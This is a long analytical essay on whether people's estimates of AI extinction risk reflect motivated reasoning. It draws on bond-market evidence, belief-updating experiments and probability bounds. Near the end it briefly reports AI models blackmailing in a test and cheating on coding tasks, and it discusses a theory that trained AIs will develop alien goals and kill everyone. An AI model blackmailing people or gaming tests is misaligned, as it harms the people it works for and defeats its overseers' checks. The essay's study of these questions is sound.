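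Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 1.8% a year. With no risk of extinction, r is 2.8%, so a saver would lend £100 for a year in return for £102.80. If there is a 2% chance of extinction each year, the saver has only a 98% chance of being alive to spend the repayment, so they want £102.80 / 0.98, or about £104.90. The rule gives 4.8% instead of 4.9% because it is an approximation. Either way, the risk adds about two percentage points to the interest rate.

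A risk of 2% a year implies a very high p(doom), since it compounds to 45% over 30 years. If investors believed that the risk over 30 years was 10%, δ would be about 0.35%, and the interest rate would rise by only about a third of a point, which nobody could pick out among the rate's other changes. In 2022 alone, the 30-year real rate in the United States rose by two points, from −0.4% to 1.6%, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policies.

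Fast growth would have a much larger effect. At the same values of ρ and γ, growth of 30% a year would push the real rate to 31%. Chow and colleagues combined extinction and fast growth in a model based on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who studies when advanced AI might arrive. They gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising in steps to 4%. If it arrived, there was a 15% chance that it would kill everyone and an 85% chance of 30% growth. The 30-year real rate in the model was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible. With a 50% chance of arrival by 2032, the rate rose by 6.5 points.

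Actual rates were far lower, at 1.6% at the end of 2022, and had never exceeded 5% in the data. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely for decades or investors are badly wrong. If investors are wrong, anybody who expects AI soon can profit by betting that rates will rise. They estimate that at least $1 trillion would change hands in the market for US government debt alone. They add that Christiano, the alignment researcher from the Olympiad disagreement, has written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds, so at least one person worried about AI has made such a trade.

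This argument is about when AI will transform the world and depends little on whether it will do so safely. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A pessimist and an optimist who expect transformative AI at the same time therefore expect almost the same interest rate, and a low rate is evidence against both their views.

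The argument has weak points even on timing. Chow and colleagues found that high real rates tended to precede fast growth in four countries, but they ran no formal statistical tests, and they found essentially no evidence on how extinction risk affects rates. They also note that a disaster with survivors could lower rates, because people save more when they expect hard times. An AI catastrophe that killed 10% of the world's population might be such a disaster. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that growth often brings better goods as well as more of them. If AI will let people buy things that no money can buy today, such as a cure for ageing, they may want to save more now, which would lower rates.

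Investors may also have been wrong. Todd compared forecasts and found that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress. There is no obvious reason bond traders should have done better, particularly if Yudkowsky is right about their incentives.

### Bond yields when new models appear

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how interest rates moved when investors learned something new about AI. In the July 2026 version, they examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured the yields on US government bonds, the annual return a buyer gets by holding a bond until it is repaid.

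Long-term yields fell around the release of the new models, although by Chow and colleagues' reasoning they should have risen if the models made transformative AI seem closer. The average drop exceeded a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. It typically started before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number in each year. Allowing for the number of bonds examined, chance would produce changes as extreme as the real ones about 4% of the time within 15 trading days on either side of a release. Within 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out luck.

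They then divided the releases into good and bad news about the speed of progress, according to whether the median predicted date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). Yields fell around the first group, and chance would produce changes that extreme less than 1% of the time over the shorter period and 4% of the time over the longer one. A stricter test, which shifted the yields in time and kept the release dates fixed, gave 3% and 12%. They found no clear change around the other 13 releases. Leaving out any three releases did not change the direction of the pattern, but sometimes made it statistically insignificant. Neither the S&P 500 index nor Nvidia's share price moved consistently.

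In the simplest economic model, yields fall when investors expect slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. That outcome could be extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering, since a bond is worthless in either case. If extreme outcomes alone explained the average fall, each release must have lowered their annual probability by about 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over all 30 releases. Investors must then have started with an annual probability of at least 2.93%, which compounds to 59% over 30 years. Bond traders are very unlikely to have ever believed this. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

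They also have direct evidence that a change in the fear of extinction isn't the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices, but that ratio did change for long-term bonds.

Other economists have offered explanations in which investors welcome the news about AI. Caleb Maresca argues that AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while those who rely on safe bonds expect to be poorer and save more. Ricardo Caballero argues that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of what they gain. Howard Kung and his co-authors suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. The price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases, which counts against their explanation. Andrews and Farboodi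 say that they cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations with their data.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Those releases may not have been disappointing. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose by 0.5 points around the 13 "slower" releases and by 1.3 points around the 17 "faster" ones. Investors may have heard good news in both cases, but less of it from the "slower" releases.

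### What a price cannot say about a person

The study is reasonable evidence that investors take large effects from AI seriously, but it cannot show whether any particular person's p(doom) comes from motivated reasoning. A market price combines the trades of pension funds, banks, governments and speculators, many of whom hold bonds because regulations require it or because they expect to sell them next month. The same yield could result if every investor saw a small risk, or if a few saw a large one and the rest had never thought about it.

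Suppose we could nevertheless infer a probability of extinction from bond prices, and it was 3% by 2050. A pessimist at 40% and a sceptic at 0.01% would both disagree with it. Either might be engaged in motivated reasoning, but they might also know something about AI that most traders don't, or doubt that traders can profit from predicting the end of the world. We couldn't tell which from the gap between their estimate and the market's.

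As Kunda would predict, both camps also have a plausible argument available. People who like what prices imply can say that markets are efficient, while people who dislike it can reply that nobody profits from foreseeing extinction. As with proxy bets, it helps if people commit beforehand to how they will interpret the evidence. A sceptic who cites low interest rates as proof that AI is far off should say how much a rise of three percentage points would change their mind, and a pessimist who dismisses low rates should be equally willing to dismiss high ones.

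## How experiments measure unequal responses to good and bad news

A person's bets and investments show, at best, what they believe now. A motive might be easier to see when the belief changes. Someone who wants AI to be safe might accept reassuring evidence quickly and look for faults in alarming evidence. Researchers use the term "asymmetric updating" for changing a belief more after welcome evidence than after equally strong unwelcome evidence. Most disputes in this field are about whether the two kinds of evidence were equally strong.

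### The standard experiment

In the cleanest version, participants take an intelligence test and estimate the probability that they scored in the top half. The experimenter then gives each participant a message saying whether they did, and explains that such messages are right three times in four. Participants estimate that probability again. The experimenter compares each change with the one Bayes' rule requires, separately for people who got good news and bad news.

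The comparison has to be in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), because a message of a given reliability should always shift log-odds by the same amount. A message that is right 75% of the time is three times as likely if what it says is true as if it is false. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so good news should add 1.10 to a participant's log-odds and bad news should subtract 1.10. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary participant who starts at 60%.

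| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds before the message | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Change required by Bayes' rule | +1.10 | −1.10 |
| Probability required by Bayes' rule | 82% | 33% |
| Probability the participant states | 75% | 50% |
| Actual change in log-odds | +0.69 | −0.41 |
| Share of the required change | 63% | 37% |

The gap between 63% and 37% is the sign of a motive. This participant also updates too little in both cases, which psychologists call conservatism, but that doesn't indicate a motive because a person can be slow to believe anything.

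Measuring updates in percentage points would give the wrong answer for many estimates of p(doom). Suppose a sceptic at 2% and a pessimist at 90% both follow Bayes' rule exactly, and both receive evidence as strong as the message above. Alarming evidence should raise the sceptic's estimate by 3.8 points, to 5.8%, while reassuring evidence should lower it by only 1.3 points, to 0.7%. The pessimist's estimate should rise by 6.4 points or fall by 15. An observer comparing these point changes would conclude that the sceptic overreacts to bad news and the pessimist to good news, although neither is biased.

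### Results for beliefs about oneself

In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave participants objective information about their own intelligence and looks. After good news, participants updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, they largely ignored the strength of the evidence, updated unpredictably, and became reluctant to learn more. In a control task unrelated to participants' own qualities, the direction of the news made no difference. If poor arithmetic alone had caused the pattern, it should have appeared in the control task too.

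*How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) used a different task, which many psychologists have since copied. Nineteen people lay in a brain scanner and estimated their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw how common the misfortune was among people like them. In a second session, they estimated all 80 again. Someone who first estimated their risk of cancer at 40% and learned that the average was 30% had received good news, and might lower their estimate to 31%. Someone who first said 10% had received bad news, and might raise theirs only to 14%.

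For each extra percentage point of error in their original estimate, people revised it by an average of 0.72 points after good news and 0.33 points after bad news. All 19 participants showed a difference in that direction. They remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

Later experiments with messages of known reliability gave mixed results. Markus Möbius and colleagues gave students noisy feedback on their rank in an intelligence test, and found that the students updated their beliefs too little after both kinds of news, especially bad news. Alexander Coutts compared questions about ability, questions with only money at stake and questions with nothing at stake, and found that people updated in much the same way on all three. Kai Barron found no asymmetry when only financial prizes were at stake. If people do respond more to good news,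 the effect seems to depend on self-image, and a prize is not enough to produce it.

### Whether the method creates the effect

*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah et al., 2016) argues that the results of the misfortune task are a statistical artefact. Shah and colleagues ran simulations and five experiments, and found no evidence of optimistic updating when they compared people's updates with Bayes' rule.

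One of their objections concerns how the task sorts news into good and bad. Garrett and Sharot's (2017) reply, *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, illustrates it with a person who puts their own chance of being robbed at 10% and the chance for people like them at 40%, perhaps because they live in a quiet street. The person then learns that the true average is 30%. Their own odds were one sixth of the average odds, and if they keep that ratio, their estimate should fall from 10% to 6.7%. But the experimenter compares 30% with 10%, classifies the news as bad and expects the estimate to rise, so a participant who has reasoned correctly appears to have rejected bad news.

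Garrett and Sharot answer that two earlier studies asked participants for both estimates, sorted the news correctly and still found the asymmetry, because few answers had previously been misclassified. They also dispute a simulation in which perfect Bayesians seemed to favour good news. The effect arose because nearly all the simulated people had evidence that they were safer than average. The mean ratio of a person's own odds to the average odds was 0.70 in the simulation but 1.12 among Garrett and Sharot's real participants, which is close enough to 1 that the simulated effect should vanish.

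Garrett and Sharot objected in turn to the misfortunes Shah and colleagues had chosen. If something happens to 10% of people, a guess can be 90 points too high but only 10 points too low, so there is more room to correct downwards. Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who answered at random, using the frequencies from two of Shah and colleagues' experiments. Although random answers can't reflect wishes, the participants in every simulated experiment seemed to favour good news about misfortunes and bad news about pleasant events. Shah and colleagues had reported this same reversal as evidence against optimism. When the frequencies were spread evenly around 50%, the false effect appeared in only 5% of simulations. Anyone who runs the task on AI risk will have this problem, because a forecast such as the expert panel's 2% by 2050 leaves almost no room for participants to guess too low.

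The debate continued with studies of neutral events, where wishful thinking could not explain biased updating. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, ran three versions of the task on 300 people. They again found what looked like biased updating, and the results varied with the sample and the statistical technique. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, asked 100 people about events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and found no asymmetry.

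Garrett and Sharot also reanalysed Burton and colleagues' data together with a fourth experiment, 500 people in all, and concluded that the bias was absent, but their table supports this only weakly. On one of the four measures, chance would produce a difference as large as the one they found only 0.1% of the time. On the other three the figure was 6% or 7%, just above the usual 5% threshold. They also had not registered the plan for their new experiment in advance.

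The two camps have argued for a decade, and each has found flaws in the other's experimental designs. People probably resist some bad news about themselves, but the misfortune task can't yet measure how strongly.

The confusion between personal and average risk does not arise for p(doom), because human extinction would affect everyone. But the evidence for asymmetry is also weaker for shared risks. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked people about risks to themselves and to the population. People updated unequally on both, but their initial beliefs could explain the difference for population risks.

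### Opposite asymmetries about the climate

Climate change is a better model for AI risk than robbery, because the danger is shared and people have taken sides. Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2016), in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, found that people who strongly believed in man-made warming and people who doubted it updated in opposite directions. Sunstein (2018) reports in *How do People Really Think about Climate Change?* that the researchers recruited 302 Americans online and sorted them into strong, moderate and weak believers by their views on the Paris agreement, on whether humans are warming the planet, and on whether they were environmentalists.

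Participants read that many scientists expected warming of up to 6°F, and gave their own estimates. Half were then told to assume that prominent scientists had reassessed the matter and now expected only 1 to 5°F. The other half were told to assume that the new estimate was 7 to 11°F.

| | First estimate | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak believers | 3.6°F | Down about 1 | About none |
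| Moderate believers | 5.9°F | Down about 1.5 | Up about 1.5 |
| Strong believers | 6.3°F | Down 0.9 | Up nearly 2 |

Sunstein's explanation is that strong believers want to be vindicated. For them, news that the planet will warm less also means they worried too much. Weak believers have no such conflict, because a forecast of less warming is good for the planet and also suggests they were right. He expects the two groups' beliefs to move further apart when both see the same mixture of evidence. If people respond to news about AI risk in the same way, one reassuring and one alarming result would together leave pessimists more pessimistic and sceptics more sceptical.

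However, the bad news was more surprising to weak believers than the good news. Measured from the middle of each range, the good news was only 0.6 degrees below their first estimate, while the bad news was 5.4 degrees above it. A person can reasonably doubt a forecast so far from everything they had heard before. When the researchers repeated the study without first mentioning the 6 degrees, weak believers did respond to bad news, by 1.4 degrees compared with 1.85 for good news. The strong believers' result is harder to explain this way. The good news was 3.3 degrees from their first estimate and the bad news 2.7, but they moved about twice as far towards the bad news.

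Sunstein also admits that perfect Bayesians could have produced both patterns. In his example, Joe gives a 10% chance to 5 degrees of warming, 30% to 6 degrees and 20% to 7. Asked for one number, he says 6. Suppose bad news doubles the weight of 7 degrees relative to the rest. That weight rises from 20 to 40, above the 30 for 6 degrees, so Joe now says 7. Equally strong good news raises the weight of 5 degrees only from 10 to 20, so Joe still says 6. He has treated both pieces of evidence alike, but his answer changes only after the bad news. The researchers can't rule this out because they recorded each person's single best guess, not the spread around it.

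In *How people update their beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Wullenkord and colleagues (2023) saw a serious weakness in the earlier study's reliance on one question and an invented piece of news. They wrote scenarios about consequences such as flooding and water shortages, and showed participants real scientific projections. In their first study, of 278 people in Germany, participants updated their beliefs slightly more after bad news. Their second, of 306 people, found no clear difference. People with weaker environmental attitudes leaned more towards good news, as Sunstein would predict, but the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.18, so attitudes accounted for just 2 or 3% of the variation between people.

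Kube and colleagues' samples were young, well educated and about 70% female, so they probably contained few committed doubters. Even so, their results make it unlikely that the opposite asymmetries are as large as they appeared in Sunstein's data, which had a single answer per person.

### When people start from different beliefs

The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raise a more general objection, similar to one Druckman and McGrath make about research on public opinion. People on opposite sides of a political question differ in what they already believe as well as what they want, so two fair-minded people may disagree about how good a study is.

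Suppose a source either always tells the truth or always lies, with equal probability, and it announces that a new AI model is safe. Someone who was already 80% sure of this should now think it 80% likely that the source is truthful, and someone who was 20% sure should think it 20% likely. Both are following Bayes' rule, but the result looks just like motivated reasoning because each trusts the source when it agrees with them and distrusts it when it doesn't. When a pessimist dismisses a reassuring safety report from an AI company, or a sceptic dismisses an alarming one from a campaign group, an onlooker can't tell whether the cause is motivated reasoning or Bayesian updating.

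Thaler's experiment on political facts avoids this objection. Participants gave an estimate they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, then received a message saying only that it was one or the other. Whatever they believed about the topic, they began by giving either message a 50% chance of being right, so different starting beliefs cannot explain why they trusted messages more when they suited their party.

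The design relies on participants stating their true midpoint. If someone privately thinks there is a 55% chance that the answer is above the number they gave, they should rationally trust "above" 10 percentage points more than "below", a gap as large as the one Thaler found. But participants slanting their answers to favour their own side would mostly cause errors that hide the bias. For example, a sceptic who understates how often AI systems misbehave to make a point has good reason to believe a message that the true figure is higher.

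Thaler has also used the design on questions such as deaths from childhood cancer, where an answer can be good or bad news without helping anyone's politics or self-image. He found no bias towards good news on these questions. Hope for the world in general therefore seems to distort beliefs less than loyalty to a side does. This is a reason to take reputation at least as seriously as hopes and fears as a possible source of bias among pessimists and sceptics.

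### How people judge data about AI

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) tested in Germany whether attitudes to AI affect how people read figures about its performance. One table gave the results of a survey on parking permits. When clerks handled the applications, 348 people were satisfied and 98 were not. When AI handled them, 202 were satisfied and 41 were not. The clerks had more satisfied customers, but the AI had the higher satisfaction rate, 83% against 78%. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so that the clerks had the higher rate. A control group saw them labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

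This study had 1,692 participants. A second study, with 2,464, used similar tables about the safety of self-driving cars and about predicting whether prisoners would reoffend. All participants had earlier filled in a questionnaire on their feelings about AI.

On parking permits, people were about 20 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose the right answer when it strongly suited their feelings about AI, and over 20 points less likely when it strongly conflicted with them. The pattern for self-driving cars was similar. On reoffending, people did worse when the right answer was unwelcome, but did not clearly do better when it was welcome. Both people who liked AI and people who disliked it showed the bias. Participants' wish for stricter regulation, which is closer to the political debate over AI risk, mattered much less. It had a clear effect only on reoffending, where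 it lowered the share of correct answers by up to 15 points.

The control group shows that these errors weren't simply failures of arithmetic, but it doesn't rule out different starting beliefs as a cause. Only 52% of the answers about parking permits were right, which is close to chance, so many people were probably guessing. Someone who can't work out the table, and who believes that AI usually does such jobs well, would sensibly guess that it did well here. People had no such beliefs about Municipality A. Hemesath and Tepe also note that people may treat a table as a signal from a source they can doubt. Their results are good evidence that attitudes to AI affect how people read data about it, but weaker evidence that wishes are the cause. The results also concern everyday services, and people who misread a table about parking permits might still think carefully about extinction.

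Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, gave people in Austria, Germany and the UK a quiz about news on immigration, climate change, inequality and science. Participants took it twice, the second time with an informative but sometimes wrong report on each item. They were less willing to give up an answer that fitted their views than one that didn't, though this might partly reflect greater confidence in the answers that fitted. The bias in judging the news was also larger than in earlier research with easier questions, so difficulty may increase it.

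Intelligence offered limited protection against motivated reasoning. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were better at accepting facts that contradicted their views. But on the science items, which touched on controversial and conspiratorial claims, more educated people showed more motivated reasoning, and people with higher test scores were more inclined to resist unwelcome reports. Cefala and colleagues suggest that such people's scientific opinions are a bigger part of their identity. Neither camp can assume that its experts are immune on a question as hard as p(doom).

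### What counts as good news about AI

Applying any of these tests to AI requires deciding which evidence a person would welcome. This is fairly simple for sceptics when the evidence is about safety. If researchers find a reliable way to control advanced AI, sceptics are more likely to live long lives and also look wise for having stayed calm, so they have two reasons to want to believe the result. Pessimists share the first reason, but they might lose their reputation, and perhaps the purpose of their career, if the result is true.

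Evidence about the speed of AI progress also gives sceptics conflicting motives. If AI stops improving, the risk falls, which is good news for a sceptic who wants to live and to have been right. But it is bad news for a sceptic who owns shares in AI companies or hopes AI will help cure ageing.

An experiment on election polls separated what people wanted from what they expected. According to BloombergQuint's *How 'Desirability Bias' Weakens Democracy* (2018), people were more likely to revise their forecasts when the polls favoured their preferred candidate, even if they had expected that candidate to lose. Pessimists about AI are in a similar position, since they expect doom and presumably hope to be wrong. If they behaved like these voters, they would accept reassurance too readily and their p(doom) would be too low for the evidence they have seen, whereas it would be too high if they behaved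 like Sunstein's strong believers.

An accuser who doesn't choose between these predictions in advance can count any asymmetry as proof. In Kube and colleagues' two studies, about 94% of participants moved at least slightly more after one kind of news than after the other, so finding some lean in a particular pessimist means almost nothing. Suppose that 94% of evidence-driven people and 98% of motivated ones show a lean in some direction. The likelihood ratio is then 1.04. If the accuser predicts beforehand that the pessimist will favour alarming evidence, perhaps 47% of evidence-driven people and 80% of motivated ones would do so, and the ratio rises to 1.7. (Apart from the 94%, these numbers are invented.)

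Averages can also hide bias. If half of a group of pessimists want comfort and the other half want to be proved right, their biases may cancel out, and the group will look unbiased even though every member is biased.

### A version for AI risk

Thaler's design could handle most of these problems if researchers applied it to checkable facts about AI. Participants would first give their p(doom) for a stated outcome and deadline. They would then answer questions such as how often a given model broke the rules in a published set of safety tests, and judge "above" and "below" messages as Thaler's participants did. Some questions should be on neutral subjects, such as the length of a river, to identify people who simply trust one of the two words more.

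Researchers would sort the messages into alarming and reassuring ones, without having to decide which were welcome. People who follow the evidence would trust both kinds equally. Sceptics who trusted reassuring messages more would be showing the bias that pessimists accuse them of. If pessimists trusted alarming messages more, a wish to be proved right would be a more likely explanation than a wish to be safe. The reverse would be true if they trusted reassuring messages more.

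The test would work much better for groups than for individuals. Suppose a person's trust varies by about 25 points from question to question for reasons unrelated to AI. To detect a 9-point bias in that person with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 62 alarming and 62 reassuring messages. A few hundred people answering ten questions each would be enough to compare pessimists with sceptics, but not to tell whether any one of them is biased.

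## Whether risk estimates drift in a predictable direction

Experimenters can fix the strength of each piece of news they present, but nobody can do that for several years of real news about AI. People who publish their estimates more than once still leave a record of how those estimates changed. Probability theory limits how a rational person's estimates can change, even if an observer doesn't know how strong each piece of news was.

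The basic limit is the martingale property, the rule that a rational person's expected future probability equals their present one. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 at 10%. A company is about to test whether its new model hides mistakes from its makers. This person thinks there is a 25% chance that it does, and would then raise their estimate to 22%. If it doesn't, they must lower their estimate to 6%, because

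0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%

If they planned to stay at 10% after the reassuring result, their average future estimate would be 13%, so they should already be at 13%. By conservation of expected evidence, if one result would raise an estimate, its absence must lower it. The fall can be much smaller than the rise, as long as the fall is correspondingly more likely.

The rule applies to the average change, so people can sometimes predict which way their estimates will move. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an example in 2023. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Their p(doom) would be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so it is 42% now. They should think there is an 80% chance that their estimate will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32.

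### How far a sceptic can expect to move

The martingale property also limits how likely large increases are. A person whose probability is p should think there is at most a 1/k chance of their estimate ever reaching k times p. If the chance were any higher, their average future estimate would exceed p even if it fell to zero in every other case. Someone at 2% should therefore expect at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 4% and at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 10%.

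Carlsmith used this bound to argue against people who dismiss AI risk but half expect to worry about it later. The philosopher David Thorstad had put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.00002%, or one in five million (Carlsmith quotes the figure without a deadline). At that level, Thorstad should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. If a sceptic with the same estimate tries an impressive new model and starts to think the risk is at least 1%, either the model was an extraordinary surprise or the old estimate was too low. If the sceptic had thought such a model more likely than not, seeing it should at most double their estimate.

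Some sceptics say they will take the risk seriously when a leading journal publishes the case for it, and until then put it below one in a thousand. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and that it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. The same reasoning applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think it less than 1% likely that their estimate will ever drop to 99%.

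Breaking the bound doesn't prove that someone's reasoning is motivated. Thorstad doubts that anyone is in a position to estimate AI risk usefully, and someone with that doubt may not have a stable number to update. Carlsmith himself broke the bound, or came close. In a 2021 report he put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%. He also thought it 65% likely that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then, which implied a risk of just under 8% if they did. He soon realised that he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk warranted if such machines existed, and more than doubled his estimate. He allows that new evidence may have justified the change, but thinks he may simply have been wrong. He advises people in this position to say "oops" and adopt the better number, even if the jump makes their earlier reasoning look bad.

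### Drift that breaks no rule

A steady drift in a risk estimate can be rational when a small chance of a large jump balances many small moves the other way. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a pessimist puts the risk of human extinction from AI by the end of 2040 at 20%, and thinks the danger is the same every year, or about 1.6% a year. If only the passing of years without extinction changes their mind, their estimate for the same deadline should fall as follows.

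| End of year, if humanity has survived | Risk of extinction by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% |
| 2027 | 18.7% |
| 2030 | 14.7% |
| 2033 | 10.6% |
| 2036 | 6.2% |
| 2039 | 1.6% |

The pessimist is 98.4% sure that the estimate will fall by 1.3 points in the first year. The other 1.6% is the chance that it will jump to 100%, so the average stays at 20%. They are also 80% confident that they will lower their estimate 14 times in a row. A perfectly rational person would leave that same record of falling estimates, though a critic who read it in 2040 might say that the pessimist had spent 14 years retreating from an exaggeration.

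A pessimist whose estimate for 2040 was still 20% at the end of 2033 would need to point to enough bad news to nearly double the remaining risk, because seven quiet years should have lowered the estimate to 10.6%. The test works only if the deadline stays fixed. If Hubinger repeated his figure for the next decade every year, each estimate would cover a different period, and the martingale property would not apply.

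A sceptic's estimate of AI risk can rationally drift upwards. Carlsmith credits an example to Katja Grace, who also studies AI risk. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall there is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down the river will say so. They will probably pass no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%, although they will still expect to survive. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks very capable AI is likely to arrive but probably harmless should grow more worried as it comes closer, until they see whether it is safe.

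This excuse can explain only a limited rise. If the danger exists only when some event happens, confirming the event divides the risk by the event's earlier probability. For the boat, dividing by 0.8 makes the risk 1.25 times as high. A sceptic who already thought very capable AI was 80% likely can use its arrival to explain a move from 1% to 1.25%, but not to 10%.

### Measuring excess movement

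A belief can also be suspicious because it moves back and forth too much. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a test for this from the martingale property. They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a rational person,

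expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

The idea is that people who change their minds should, on average, be learning something and so becoming surer. The proof takes one line of algebra. When a probability moves from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since a rational person's average q equals p, the right-hand side averages zero.

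For example, someone about to watch two coin tosses gives two heads a 25% chance, so their uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is heads, their estimate rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, their estimate falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals their initial uncertainty.

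Now take an invented pessimist whose probability of extinction by 2040 goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, and up to 30% again.

| Revision | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| 30% to 10% | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.24 |

This person has changed their mind three times and is less sure than at the start. An average excess of 0.24 across many people would be strong evidence that they were not updating rationally, but the same excess in one person is weak evidence, because the rule concerns an average over everything that might have happened. A rational person at 10% can have up to a one in three chance of reaching 30%, then up to a seven in nine chance of returning to 10%, then one in three again, so nearly 9% of rational people could follow this path. For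 a belief that starts at 10% and that events eventually settle, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that total movement must exceed 1.64 before one can reject rationality with 95% confidence. That would take more than 40 swings of 20 points. They describe such limits as conservative, but most people who publish a p(doom) would fall below even a much lower limit.

Combining many people's revisions makes the test stronger. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3. Researchers would need about 1,200 revisions of five percentage points to reach that total, since each adds 0.0025. They would need 30,000 revisions like a sceptic's move from 1% to 2%, which adds only 0.0001. The test is therefore much better suited to people with middling estimates than to firm sceptics or near-certain pessimists.

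It also misses the kind of drift accusers usually mean. Excess movement is positive when estimates tend to return towards 50%. Someone who always moved from 50% to 75% would violate the martingale property but score zero. A sceptic who let a risk of 10% fade towards zero because it was unpleasant to think about would have a negative score, but so would the rational pessimist in the table of falling estimates. If that pessimist survives to 2040, their movement is only about 0.003, while their uncertainty has fallen by 0.16. The large jumps that would balance the average occur in the histories where everybody dies, so they are never recorded.

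Finally, people's estimates move too much even on questions where they have no obvious stake. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers an explanation that involves no motive. It found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Much AI news, such as a resignation or a new test score, is weak evidence about extinction, so people who overreact to each item will change their p(doom) too much, whatever they want to be true.

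Carlsmith reports that his worry varies from day to day. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that this part changes. That would produce excess movement too, and an onlooker couldn't distinguish it from movement caused by a change of mood or company.

### Whether anything would count against the pessimists

The most common complaint about pessimists is that their estimates don't move when they should. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs trained by anything like current methods will develop alien goals and kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, the optimist who has bet on explosive growth, runs Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, with Erdil and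 Besiroglu.

Barnett and colleagues ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about AIs too weak to kill everyone, and argue that if it predicts nothing, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They say Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how easy it would be to make language models friendly, then said their theory had always allowed for it. But Yudkowsky and Soares do count some behaviour of current models as support. Their book's online appendix lists cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are human vices, so these cases fit a theory of human-like goals better than one of alien goals.

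Conservation of expected evidence makes the complaint more precise. If blackmail by a model raises the probability that it has alien goals, the absence of blackmail must lower it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its makers trained it to sound friendly and it would do so whatever its goals. This reply can be legitimate. Suppose a pessimist thinks a model is 50% likely to have alien goals, and expects it to misbehave in a test 5% of the time if it does and 1% of the time if it doesn't. Misbehaviour should then raise the pessimist's estimate to 83%, while good behaviour should lower it only to 49%.

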